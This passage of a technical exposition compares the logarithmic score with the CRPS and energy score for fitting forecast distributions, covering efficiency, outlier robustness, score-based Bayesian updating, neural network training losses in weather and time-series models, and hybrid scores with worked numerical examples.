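0.95 √(σ² + 1) + 0.05 √(σ² + 100) − σ/√2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.95 σ/√(σ² + 1) + 0.05 σ/√(σ² + 100) = 1/√2

The solution is σ = 1.10. The rare outcomes contribute little to this equation because σ/√(σ² + 100) is about 0.11. Other exponents give similar values of σ, 1.07 for β = 0.5 and 1.14 for β = 1.5.

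| | Truth | Log score fit | CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.44 | 2.44 | 1.10 |
| Outcomes inside the forecast's 50% interval | 50% | 86% | 52% |
| Outcomes inside the forecast's 95% interval | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Probability of an outcome beyond ±5 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0005% |

The log score fit is better for someone who needs the right variance. The total of 100 independent outcomes has a standard deviation of 24.4, but the CRPS fit would put it at 11. A company that used the CRPS fit to set aside capital for such a total would hold far too little. The log score fit also gives a sensible probability of exceeding 5, while the CRPS fit gives such outcomes almost no probability.

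The CRPS fit is better for someone who needs a good description of an ordinary day, or who suspects that the large values are measurement errors. Its 50% interval contains 52% of outcomes, while the log score fit's intervals are far too wide for routine use.

Neither fit describes the whole distribution. The true probability of an outcome beyond ±10 is 1.6%, but even under the log score fit it is only about 1 in 24,000. A family with heavier tails, or a mixture, would serve both users better. A large gap between the two fitted standard deviations is a warning that the family is wrong, since the two would agree with a correct family and enough data.

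Whether the log score fit matches the true variance also depends on using the normal family. A Laplace forecast fitted by the log score would instead match the mean absolute outcome, and its standard deviation would be 1.64.

### What minimum-score estimation guarantees

Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, set out the theory for fitting with any proper score. Let θ be the parameter and s(y, θ) the derivative of the score with respect to θ. The estimate is the value of θ at which s sums to zero over the data. At the parameter with the smallest divergence, the expected value of s is zero even if the model is wrong. Under regularity conditions, the estimate therefore converges to that parameter as the sample grows.

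With n cases, the estimate is approximately normal, with variance V/n. For a single parameter,

V = J/K²

where J is the expected value of s² and K is the expected derivative of s with respect to θ. With several parameters, J and K are matrices and V = K⁻¹J(K⁻¹)ᵀ. The inverse of V is the Godambe information.

When the model is correct, J and K are equal for the log score, so V is 1/K, the inverse of the Fisher information. No regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The other scores have advantages, but their estimators are somewhat less efficient.

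If the model is right, maximum likelihood has an advantage of about 5% over minimizing the CRPS when estimating the mean μ of a normal distribution, about the same as in detecting a small shift. The derivative of the CRPS with respect to μ is 1 − 2Φ(z), where z = (y − μ)/σ. Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so J = 1/3. K is 1/(σ√π), so V = J/K² = πσ²/3 ≈ 1.05σ², compared with σ² for maximum likelihood. The table extends the calculation to other parameters.

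| Parameter of a normal model | Efficiency at β = 1, relative to maximum likelihood |
|---|---|
| Mean | 95% |
| Standard deviation | 81% |
| Correlation between two variables that are in fact independent | 81% |

Fitting a standard deviation by the CRPS therefore requires about 24% more data than maximum likelihood if the distribution is normal. These figures assume that the forecaster computes the score exactly. Estimating it from a fixed set of samples adds noise.

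### Bounded influence

The fit loses efficiency but resists outliers. The influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination at a point y moves the estimate, and it is proportional to s(y, θ). Dawid and colleagues call an estimator B-robust if this function is bounded.

For a normal model, an outcome's influence on the fitted standard deviation grows with the square of its distance from the mean under the log score. Under the CRPS, one outcome among n can raise the fitted standard deviation by at most about 2σ/n, however far away it is. Replacing one of 1,000 standard normal outcomes with 20 raises the fitted standard deviation to 1.18 under the log score and to 1.002 under the CRPS. In the contaminated example, increasing the standard deviation of the rare outcomes from 10 to 100 raises the fitted value from 2.44 to 22.4 under the log score and from 1.10 to 1.11 under the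 CRPS.

The energy score with β = 1 also bounds the influence of any single outcome on the mean and scale of a multivariate model. The derivative of ‖X − y‖ with respect to the forecast's mean is a vector of length 1, so an outcome's pull on the mean stays bounded however far away it is. With β above 1, the pull grows with distance without bound.

The log score's derivative with respect to the mean is also bounded when the model is a t distribution, so boundedness depends on the model as well as the score.

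With the contaminated data, both scores estimate the centre of the distribution correctly because the distribution is symmetric, but the variance of the estimate is 5.95/n under the log score and 1.25/n under the CRPS. Maximum likelihood with a normal model would therefore need almost five times as much data as the CRPS for the same precision. When the data are clean, maximum likelihood has an advantage of 5%.

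Dawid and colleagues simulated the same mixture but used the Tsallis score, which uses powers of the density, instead of the CRPS. They built 95% confidence regions for the mean and standard deviation and checked how often these contained the main component's values, 0 and 1. Likelihood regions contained them 65% of the time with 10 observations and only 36% with 30. Coverage fell with more data because the estimated standard deviation was converging on 2.44 instead of 1. Regions from the Tsallis score, corrected for J and K being unequal, contained the values about 94% of the time with 30 observations.

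Robust scores can also do badly on clean data. For 30 draws of ten normal variables with a common correlation of 0.5, the corrected 95% interval from the Tsallis score contained the true correlation 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the power used in the score. The likelihood interval contained it 94% of the time.

### Bayesian updating with a score

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to get a posterior distribution. Since the likelihood is the exponential of minus the total log score, another score can take its place:

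posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w Σᵢ S(F_θ, yᵢ))

The sum runs over the n cases, and the learning rate w sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. Using the log score with w = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

*Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference Using Scoring Rules Estimators* (Pacchiardi and Dutta, 2021) uses the energy score this way for models that can be simulated but have no usable density. It proves that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the smallest expected score if that parameter is unique. If the model is correct, this is the true parameter. An older method, Bayesian synthetic likelihood, corresponds to the Dawid–Sebastiani score with w = 1. That score is not strictly proper, so the method cannot distinguish parameters whose distributions have the same mean and covariance.

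If the model is wrong, a posterior based on the energy score depends on the scale of measurement. A posterior for wind speed and one for its logarithm will generally concentrate on different parameters. The learning rate w has units because the energy score does, so converting data from m/s to km/h requires dividing w by 3.6^β to leave the posterior unchanged.

The need to choose w is a practical weakness of the method. With the log score and a correct model, w = 1 gives a posterior whose width matches the sampling variability of the estimate. With the energy score, the posterior variance is approximately 1/(wnK), while the sampling variance is J/(nK²). For a normal model fitted by the CRPS, these variances are equal for the mean if w = 1.69/σ and for the standard deviation if w = 5.73/σ, so no single w gives correctly sized intervals for both.

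Pacchiardi and Dutta choose w by comparing their posterior with a reference posterior from some approximate likelihood. They draw pairs of parameters from the prior, calculate for each pair the w that makes the relative support equal under both methods, and take the median of these values. This avoids repeated fitting, but it doesn't guarantee that a 95% interval contains the best parameter 95% of the time.

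They also bound the average divergence under the posterior without assuming a correct model or a unique best parameter. The bound applies when outcomes are at most a distance B apart, and the excess over the best achievable divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is too loose to help choose a sample size. With β = 1, guaranteeing an excess below 0.01B with 95% probability would take about 4.7 million cases, before counting the effect of the prior.

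Their proof of robustness to outliers also requires bounded outcomes, but in their simulations the energy-score posterior was robust even with unbounded outcomes. This is probably because the difference between the scores of two parameter values is bounded when β = 1, so one outlier can change their relative support only by a limited factor.

The sampling algorithm introduces another approximation because it computes the fair estimate of the energy score from m simulations for each proposed parameter. That estimate is unbiased, but its exponential is not, so the algorithm targets a slightly different posterior for each m. Pacchiardi and Dutta prove that the difference vanishes as m grows. In their experiments, the target hardly changed once m exceeded a threshold, typically a few hundred, and the sampler performed badly when m was very small.

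Later work extends the method to other models. *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the energy-score posterior partly because it is more robust to outliers than the ordinary posterior. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) combines it with priors for generators without a density. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the energy score to learn a correction that brings samples from an approximate posterior closer to the exact one.

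Forecast data usually arrive in sequence, and the best parameter then needs a careful definition. *Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with outcomes Y_t = X₀ + X_t, where all the X's are independent standard normal variables. The forecaster predicts every outcome with one constant and uses squared error. The constant with the lowest expected error over all possible series is 0. Within any one series, X₀ is fixed, so the sample mean converges to X₀, which is also the best constant for predicting the next outcome.

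Sinha Roy and colleagues therefore aim for the parameter with the smallest expected score one step ahead, given everything observed so far. They build the posterior from the sum of the scores of successive one-step forecasts, and prove that it concentrates on the best predictive parameter under conditions that allow strong dependence over time. In a test on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, their method forecast better in the long run than an ensemble Kalman filter with a misspecified model. This comparison is relevant because the Kalman filter is a standard way to update weather forecasts with new observations, but a filter with a correct model would have been harder to beat.

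## The two scores as training losses

Minimum-score estimation assumes that we can find the parameters with the best score. A neural network can have hundreds of millions of parameters and approaches a good setting by gradient descent. Each step averages the loss over a batch of past cases and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Two strictly proper losses can have the same ideal forecast and still produce different networks, because their gradients differ in size, noise and the computation they require.

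### A training step with the log score

To use the log score, the network's output must define a density. The usual choice is a Gaussian. For each case the network outputs a mean vector μ and a triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries, and the forecast covariance is Σ = LLᵀ, which is always a valid covariance matrix. With five variables this takes 20 numbers. The gradient of the log score with respect to the mean is

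−Σ⁻¹(y − μ)

and with respect to the covariance it is

½Σ⁻¹ − ½Σ⁻¹(y − μ)(y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹

The inverse covariance therefore determines how much each error affects the gradient for the mean. Suppose the forecast for the two wind farms has a mean of 8 m/s at each, standard deviations of 2 m/s and correlation 0.9. If the outcome is 5 m/s at both, the gradient for the mean has length 0.56. If it is 5 m/s at one and 11 m/s at the other, the error vector has the same length, but the gradient has length 10.6, because the forecast gave a very low probability to such a large difference between the sites.

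### A training step with the energy score

A network trained with the energy score outputs samples. It receives random numbers along with the usual inputs, and running it twice with different random numbers gives two samples for the same case. Each sample is a fixed function of the inputs, random numbers and parameters, so the computer can differentiate it with respect to the parameters.

With m samples and the fair estimate, the gradient with respect to sample xᵢ is

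(1/m) (xᵢ − y)/‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where the sum runs over the other samples. Descent moves each sample towards the outcome and away from the other samples. Take the samples (5, 4) and (11, 12) and the outcome (5, 12). The pull on the first sample is half a unit straight up, and the push from the second sample is half a unit in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The net move is (−0.3, 0.1). For the second sample the net move is (−0.2, 0.4).

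Because each pull has the same strength at any distance, the gradient for the mean in the wind example has length 0.87 both for the outcome that fits the forecast correlation and for the one that contradicts it. The energy score's weak response to dependence therefore also appears in training.

With other exponents, the pull is multiplied by β times the distance to the power β − 1, so distant samples count for more when β is above 1. *Energy-Tweedie* (Leban, 2025) points out that the gradient with respect to the outcome averages only directions at β = 1 but weights them by distance at β = 2, where it depends only on the forecast mean.

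*Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Pathak, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical implementation, Enformer. It copies each input sequence m times, adds independent noise to every copy, and runs all the copies through a transformer at once. The loss is computed on a single vector containing all the series at all the future hours, which has 23,112 entries for 963 road sensors over 24 hours.

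### Gradient noise and the number of samples

For a given batch of cases, the gradient of the log score is exact for a Gaussian output, while the gradient of the energy score also contains noise from the forecast samples. For a normal forecast of one variable that already matches the true distribution, the derivative of the sampled energy score with respect to the forecast mean is the share of samples above the outcome minus the share below. With m samples, its variance is 1/3 + 2/(3m), compared with 1/3 for the exact CRPS.

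The table gives the variance of the gradient relative to the exact CRPS. The last two columns are relative to m = 2 and assume that each sample takes one pass through the network and the total number of passes is fixed, so more samples mean fewer cases.

| Samples per case | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean, equal passes | Standard deviation, equal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
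| 4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

If drawing samples takes a lot of computation, it is therefore better to use that computation for more cases than for more samples per case, and two to four samples are enough. Pathak and colleagues found similar results when they varied the number of samples m from 1 to 8 on six datasets. The error of most models levelled off or reached its minimum between 2 and 5 samples, and 7 or 8 brought no consistent improvement.

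Large ensembles matter more in evaluation than in training because the test set is limited. In training, the sampling noise averages out over millions of cases, provided the estimate of the energy score is unbiased. But the standard estimate is biased towards narrow forecasts, and with two samples the bias is severe.

The fair estimate also has a flaw at small m. With one variable and two samples, it is zero when the outcome lies between the samples and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer one. The farther sample therefore never gets a gradient. If one sample equals the outcome, the estimate is zero wherever the other sample is.

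In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) warn that this degeneracy becomes more likely in the low-precision arithmetic that large networks use. They therefore train on 95% of the fair CRPS plus 5% of the standard one, which they call the almost fair CRPS. With two samples, a stray sample 10 units away then adds 0.125 to the loss. The mixture introduces a small bias, so by the same calculation as for the standard estimate, the best normal forecast has a standard deviation about 5% too small with two samples and about 2% too small with four. They also rewrite the loss as a sum of positive terms, which avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

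### Time and memory

The computation needed for sampling depends on where the randomness enters. If the network outputs a Gaussian, it runs once per case, and drawing extra samples from the output takes little computation. If the noise enters the network itself, every sample needs its own pass, and the intermediate results of all the passes must stay in memory to calculate the gradient. In Enformer, the network's computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, m. The number of pairwise distances grows with m², but calculating them takes little computation compared with running the network.

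In weather models, memory limits the number of samples per training case. Lang and colleagues train their 1° model with four samples per case and their 0.25° model with two, to reduce the computing resources needed. Training the 0.25° model took about seven days on 128 graphics processors. Their software can split a group of four samples across 16 processors.

A likelihood model needs only one pass per case, but its density must be computable. A full covariance matrix for 100 variables has 5,050 distinct entries. For the 87 million values in a global weather map at 0.25°, it would have about 4 × 10¹⁵. Likelihood models of many variables therefore restrict the covariance, for example to a few common factors plus independent noise, or use networks whose change-of-variables term is quick to compute.

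### How training fails

The log score has no lower limit, so a flexible network that memorizes its training outcomes can keep lowering the loss by shrinking the forecast spread around them. Each tenfold reduction in standard deviation lowers the loss by 2.3 nats per variable. The CRPS also falls as the spread shrinks, but reducing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by only 0.02, and it cannot fall below zero.

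The small variances then make training unstable. If the forecast standard deviation is 0.01 and the forecast mean misses the next observation by 1, the gradient of the log score with respect to the mean has magnitude 10,000, enough to dominate a batch of several thousand cases. The corresponding CRPS gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Variances can also become too large. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, trained networks with Gaussian outputs on weekly electricity data already scaled to a common size. With the log score, some forecast variances and covariances were still very large, which they attribute to outliers. As with the normal model fitted to contaminated data, the log score is minimized only when the spread accounts for the rare large errors.

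The energy score is more stable, but a network trained on it can learn the dependence between variables poorly. With many variables, the noise from using only a handful of samples can hide weak correlations. The network can learn the means and spreads long before it learns the correlations, and the loss hardly changes in between.

### Freedom of design

The energy score can be used to train any network that turns random numbers into samples. The network needs no invertible layers or assumed distribution, and it produces each forecast in one pass. The single pass matters most for large forecasts, because the alternatives that don't restrict the density are slow. A diffusion model, for example, starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, so it needs many passes for each forecast.

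The two approaches are related. A diffusion model uses the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which for Gaussian noise can be computed from a denoiser trained with squared error. Leban generalizes this relation. If the noise has a density proportional to exp(−λ‖u‖), the gradient is −λ times the gradient of the energy score of the distribution of the clean data given the noisy value. A network that samples from this distribution can therefore supply the gradient that a diffusion sampler needs, whichever strictly proper score it was trained with.

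### A better loss or a better match

Most experiments train one copy of a network on each loss and compare the copies on a test set. If one copy scores better, its loss may train networks better, or may only be more similar to the test score.

The two normal distributions fitted to contaminated data in the previous section exactly minimize their respective scores, so the example shows the effect of a better match without any training difficulty.

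| Fitted by | Expected log score, nats | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.31 | 1.03 |
| CRPS | 3.47 | 0.91 |

Each fit does better on the score it was trained with. If an experiment reported only the right-hand column, the CRPS would look like the better loss by 12%. The evidence for a loss is stronger when its fit does better on the other score, or on a third measure that both fits should get right.

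### The same network with two losses

Kan, Park and colleagues (2022) made an early controlled comparison of the two losses in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster*. Their model forecasts a whole horizon of one series at once, such as the next 24 hours. It does this by transforming random numbers with the gradient of a convex function represented by a neural network. They trained one version on the energy score, with 50 samples per case, and another by maximum likelihood. The likelihood version learns the inverse transformation, so drawing a forecast from it requires solving a small optimization problem.

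The table gives two test scores, averaged over three training runs. The interval score is computed separately for each time step. It rewards narrow prediction intervals and penalizes outcomes outside them. M4 is a forecasting competition with series from many fields.

| Data | Energy score, energy-trained | Energy score, likelihood-trained | Interval score, energy-trained | Interval score, likelihood-trained |
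|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 891.1 | 893.6 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Traffic | 0.060 | 0.062 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| M4 daily | 619.2 | 622.0 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| M4 weekly | 1,122.6 | 1,107.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| M4 monthly | 2,554.6 | 2,839.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| M4 yearly | 1,859.4 | 1,913.2 | 36.7 | 38.8 |

The network trained on the energy score achieves a better energy score than the likelihood version in five of the six cases, all but the weekly data. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs except on the monthly data, where the standard deviation for the likelihood version is exactly zero, which suggests a single run. Results on the interval score are mixed. With this flexible model, the choice of loss made little difference.

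### Cloud properties from satellite images

Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, found a much larger gap. Their network takes six satellite channels and outputs a five-variable Gaussian over cloud properties such as optical thickness and the share of ice. Using about 25 million simulated pixels, they trained one version on the energy score and another on the log score. They trained a third version, which outputs only a point estimate, on squared error. They made each version with and without artificial noise in the inputs. The table shows the results with noise.

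| Test measure | Energy score | Log score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 3.96 | 6.08 | – |
| Root mean squared error, log optical thickness | 0.540 | 0.664 | 0.566 |
| Root mean squared error, cloud fraction | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.165 |
| Root mean squared error, ice fraction | 0.167 | 0.237 | 0.182 |

Without noise, the energy scores were 2.52 and 5.01. Franzoni and colleagues report that small predicted variances made training on the log score unstable.

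Only the first row could be explained by a match between the training loss and the test score. A Gaussian fitted by the log score and a point estimate fitted by squared error both have the true conditional mean at their optimum, even if the real distribution isn't Gaussian. But the log-trained network's errors are 11% to 30% larger than those of the squared-error network across the five properties, so its training stopped well short of the optimum. The energy-trained network's errors are 5% to 10% smaller than those of the network trained on squared error itself.

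However, the design favoured the energy score. Franzoni and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and architecture by trying 250 configurations, all trained on the energy score, and used the best one for the log score too. The log score's gradients can grow without limit, so it probably needs a smaller learning rate. The study shows that the log score is fragile under settings chosen for another loss, but it doesn't show that the log score would still do worse after its own tuning. Franzoni and colleagues did not report test log scores.

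The energy-trained network also learned the dependence between variables, at least when there were five. Its covariances agreed well, including in sign, with those estimated directly from training pixels with similar inputs. Its spread was slightly too large, with 69% to 76% of outcomes within one standard deviation of the mean instead of 68%.

### MVG-CRPS

Zheng and Sun looked for a loss that is as robust as the CRPS but needs no samples. MVG-CRPS applies to Gaussian forecasts. It rotates the variables to the principal axes of the forecast covariance, where they are uncorrelated, and adds up the exact CRPS along each axis:

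MVG-CRPS = Σᵢ √λᵢ · CRPS(Φ, wᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the forecast variance along axis i, wᵢ is the error along that axis in forecast standard deviations, and CRPS(Φ, w) is the score of a standard normal forecast when the outcome is w.

The loss scores one axis at a time but still responds to correlations. For any set of perpendicular axes, the lowest expected score is proportional to the sum of the true standard deviations along them, and this sum is smallest for the true principal axes. At the two wind farms, where the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviations are 2.76 and 0.63 m/s along the principal axes and 2 m/s along each site axis. Ignoring the correlation therefore raises the expected loss by 18%, compared with 4.3% for the energy score, although a larger percentage doesn't by itself make an error easier to detect. Zheng and Sun prove that the loss is strictly proper among Gaussian distributions.

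They compared the three losses on 13 datasets with two networks, the recurrent GPVar and a transformer. The test score was the CRPS of the sum of all the series. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 13, on which the first loss did better.

| Comparison | GPVar | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MVG-CRPS against log score | 12 | 11 |
| Energy score against log score | 9 | 7 |
| MVG-CRPS against energy score | 8 | 7 |

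MVG-CRPS clearly beats the log score as a training loss, and the energy score beats it by less, though MVG-CRPS and the energy score are nearly tied. But the test score is itself a CRPS, and it evaluates only the forecast of the total. Zheng and Sun observed wide forecasts after log-score training, which is what the log score rewards when a Gaussian has to cover outliers. They also report energy scores but not log scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the gains come from better training or from a training loss that more closely matches the test score.

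The difference in speed is clearer. On hourly electricity data, one pass through the training set took 0.40 minutes with the log score, 0.38 with MVG-CRPS and 11.17 with the energy score. Across the datasets, the energy score was 16 to 47 times slower than the log score. Much of the slowdown probably comes from the number of samples, since the paper's illustrative example uses 50 to 150 per case, far more than training needs.

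With many series, MVG-CRPS can take more computation than the log score. If the covariance is made of a few common factors plus independent noise, the log score can be computed without handling the full matrix. MVG-CRPS cannot use this shortcut because it needs the covariance's principal axes, though Zheng and Sun suggest that giving every series the same noise variance would help.

### Fine-tuning a tabular model

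Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether a model trained on a given score does best when evaluated by that score. They used TabPFN, a network pretrained on many tables, which predicts a distribution for one response variable from example rows. They fine-tuned it with different losses, including energy scores with several values of β, and evaluated every version on a wide range of scores.

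Versions trained at a given β did not consistently rank best at that β. The version trained at β = 0.5 was among the best at every β tested, including 1, where the score is the CRPS. Since it did well even when the test score used a different β, β = 0.5 seems to be a better training loss here, at least for short fine-tuning. This may be because large errors have less influence at small β, but Landsgesell and colleagues did not isolate the cause and say that the training budget, model capacity and other settings may have played a role. They recommend tuning the loss like any other setting. The study covers a single response variable, so it provides no evidence about learning dependence between variables.

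### Where likelihood training remains

Most models that output a full joint density still train on the log score, as Zheng and Sun acknowledge. Hirsch's model of German electricity prices is a recent example. It has only 24 variables and adds correlations in stages, which avoids much of the instability. In such a setting, the log score uses the data efficiently, and estimating the energy score from samples would only add noise.

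Results for large neural forecasters are mixed. On four of six standard datasets, Enformer had a lower CRPS of the total than all ten other models, which included normalizing flows and copula models trained by likelihood. On solar power it scored 0.242, against 0.353 for a transformer with a normalizing flow. The flow did better on road traffic, scoring 0.050 against 0.064 for Enformer, and the two were about equal on Wikipedia page views. Enformer took 5.4 seconds per pass through the traffic data, compared with 8.5 for the flow and 30.1 for a diffusion model. These comparisons are between whole models, so the architecture may matter as much as the loss.

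### Weather models

The largest models trained on these scores forecast the global weather. They include AIFS-CRPS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Google DeepMind's FGN, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) present in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Both forecast six hours at a time, feeding each forecast back in as the next input. Neither model is trained on the joint energy score.

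| Model | Loss | Applied to | Samples per case | Random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | Almost fair CRPS | Each variable at each grid point | 4 at 1°, 2 at 0.25° | Separate noise at each point of an internal grid |
| FGN | Fair CRPS | Each variable at each grid point | 2 | 32 random numbers shared by the whole globe |
| Enformer | Fair energy score | All series and hours jointly | Tuned, usually 2 to 5 | Noise added to every input value |

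With tens of millions of variables, a per-variable loss such as the average CRPS avoids the weakness of joint distances in high dimension, but it doesn't depend on how the variables vary together.

Any joint structure must therefore come from elsewhere. Suppose a network forecasts the two wind farms as a₁ + b₁z and a₂ + b₂z, where z is one shared random number. The CRPS at each site determines the sizes of b₁ and b₂ but not their signs, so forecasts with correlations of 1 and −1 have the same loss. Alet and colleagues attribute FGN's coherent forecasts to its architecture. The same 32 random numbers influence every layer, and the network applies the same parameters at every location, so neighbouring points respond to the noise in similar ways. Forecasting several steps during training may help too, because an incoherent map leads to worse forecasts later, but they found that the joint forecasts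 were good without it.

Their tests compare FGN with GenCast, a diffusion model trained explicitly on the joint distribution of the next weather map. FGN had better joint structure in most of the cases they examined and forecast tropical cyclone tracks significantly better. It also produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster, in just under a minute on one chip, because each step needs only one pass. But the models differ in several ways besides the loss. FGN combines four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has about 57 million in total.

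For AIFS-CRPS, the evidence about joint structure is mostly visual. Lang and colleagues compared maps of ten-day wind forecasts and found that AIFS-CRPS produced realistic detail with no visible blurring, while an earlier version trained on squared error lost small-scale features. This shows an advantage over squared error, which rewards smooth averages, but the comparison didn't include the log score. AIFS-CRPS also beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range.

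No likelihood-trained version of either model exists for comparison, and FGN in its present form could not be trained that way. For a given input, each network's six-hour forecast varies along at most 32 dimensions in a space of about 87 million, so it has no density and the log score cannot be computed. The average CRPS cannot show whether 32 dimensions are enough. Checking that requires measures that involve several locations at once, such as cyclone tracks or regional totals.

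## Combining the two scores

Each score has weaknesses as a loss and as a yardstick, which makes it tempting to add them. The hybrid score is

Hybrid(F, y) = LogS(F, y) + λ · ES(F, y)

where the positive weight λ sets how much the energy score counts. The forecast must have both a density and a finite mean, so the hybrid cannot score an ensemble, or a network that outputs only samples.

### Why the sum is proper

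Suppose S₁ and S₂ are proper, a and b are positive, and the true distribution G has a finite expected score under both. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a forecast F is worse than G under aS₁ + bS₂ by

a · D₁(F, G) + b · D₂(F, G)

Neither divergence can be negative, so the sum is proper. If S₁ is strictly proper, D₁ is positive for every forecast other than G, so the total is positive whatever D₂ is. The sum is therefore strictly proper if at least one of its parts is, and both parts of the hybrid are strictly proper.

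If the true distribution G has no mean, the condition on G requires an energy score with β below 1. Another forecast may have an infinite expected score, since that only makes it worse than G.

The proof also allows the weights to vary between cases, as long as they depend on neither the outcome nor the forecast. It even covers some terms that aren't proper scores, such as the measure of miscalibration that Wessel and colleagues add to the average score. This measure is zero for the true distribution, so adding it doesn't change the best forecast when the family contains the truth.

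Multiplying the two scores, as Ziel and Berk did with the CRPS and their copula energy score, doesn't work because an average log score can be negative. A forecaster with an average log score of −1 could improve the product by making the energy score worse.

### The weight has units

The log score is in nats and the energy score is in the units of the data, so for wind speeds in m/s, λ is in nats per m/s. A forecaster who converts the data to km/h must divide λ by 3.6 to keep the same balance between the two scores. The learning rate in Bayesian updating with the energy score also has to change with the units.

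Some researchers take this as a reason not to add the scores. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) rejects the sum of a log density and a CRPS because the weight has "no principled value". Ziel and Berk make the same objection to adding a score with units to one without. They are right that no value of λ suits every problem, but any positive value gives a proper score, and a forecaster can choose one for a particular purpose.

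For a normal forecast of one variable with standard deviation σ, the two parts of the combined score penalize a small error in the mean equally when λ = 1.77/σ. They penalize a small error in the standard deviation equally when λ = 7.09/σ, so no single λ balances the two parts for both kinds of error.

The imbalance grows with the number of variables. For d independent variables with variance 1, a small shift in every mean raises the logarithmic score, in nats, about √(2d) times as much as the energy score. When the forecast omits correlations within separate pairs of variables, the ratio is about 2.8 d^1.5. With 100 variables, the ratios are 14 for the means and 2,800 for the correlations. If λ = 14, the energy score accounts for half the penalty for wrong means and about 0.5% of the penalty for the missing correlations.

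The hybrid then ranks forecasts much as the log score does. In the earlier example with 100 variables, the forecast with a covariance estimated from 110 past cases had a worse log score than the forecast that assumed independence, but a better energy score. The hybrid would need a λ of about 4,000 to reverse the log score's ranking.

There are several ways to fix the scale:

- Divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data. λ is then in nats per standard deviation, and a change of units has no effect.
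- Match the parts on reference forecasts. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, adds the energy score to the variogram score, which was several orders of magnitude larger. Lakatos therefore multiplied the variogram score by the ratio of the two average scores on the raw weather ensemble. This ratio is useless for the log score, whose average depends on the units and can be zero. A forecaster can compare gaps between two reference forecasts instead. In the wind example, assuming independence costs 0.83 nats or about 0.07 m/s, so λ = 12 per m/s would make the two parts count equally for that error.
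- Replace the energy score with the scaled energy score, so that λ is a pure number.

Choosing λ on held-out data requires a criterion from outside the hybrid score, because hybrid scores with different λ are not comparable. The held-out log score will tend to favour a small λ, and the held-out energy score a large one. The criterion could be the loss from decisions based on the forecasts, or a rule such as "the largest λ that worsens the log score by at most 0.1 nats".

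### A hybrid fit to contaminated data

The earlier normal model for contaminated data, where 95% of outcomes have standard deviation 1 and 5% have standard deviation 10, shows what the mixture does. The expected hybrid score is smallest where

1/σ − 5.95/σ³ + λ √(2/π) [0.95 σ/√(σ² + 1) + 0.05 σ/√(σ² + 100) − 1/√2] = 0

The table gives the solutions, with the two unmixed fits at the ends.

| Loss | Fitted σ | Expected log score, nats | Expected CRPS | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Forecast probability beyond ±5 |
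|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.03 | 86% | 4.0% |
| λ = 1 | 2.15 | 2.33 | 0.99 | 82% | 2.0% |
| λ = 10 | 1.59 | 2.56 | 0.93 | 68% | 0.17% |
| λ = 100 | 1.21 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 56% | 0.004% |
| CRPS | 1.10 | 3.47 | 0.91 | 52% | 0.0005% |

If the same data were recorded in units a tenth the size, λ = 1 would give the same fit as λ = 10 in the original units.

With λ = 10, the fit recovers about four-fifths of the CRPS that the log score fit loses, and it loses about a fifth as much log score as the CRPS fit does. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about both scores, but the fit still doesn't match the data. Its 50% interval contains 68% of outcomes, and its probability of exceeding ±5 is one-eighteenth of the true value, 3.1%.

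If the normal model is correct, the hybrid loses little precision compared with maximum likelihood. For outcomes with standard deviation 1, the hybrid with λ = 1 needs less than 1% more data to reach the same precision. With λ = 10, it needs 3% more for the mean and 8% more for the standard deviation.

### What the sum does not cure

Under a Gaussian forecast, the log part still dominates for distant outcomes because it grows with the square of the distance. With a standard normal forecast and λ = 10, the two parts are about equal at an outcome of 20, but the log part is ten times larger at 200.

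A single bad reading can therefore still ruin the fit, because the energy term slows the growth of the fitted standard deviation as an outlier gets larger but does not stop it. Suppose one of 1,000 standard normal outcomes is replaced by 2,000. The fitted standard deviation is 63 with the log score, 11.9 with the combined score at λ = 10, and 1.002 with the CRPS.

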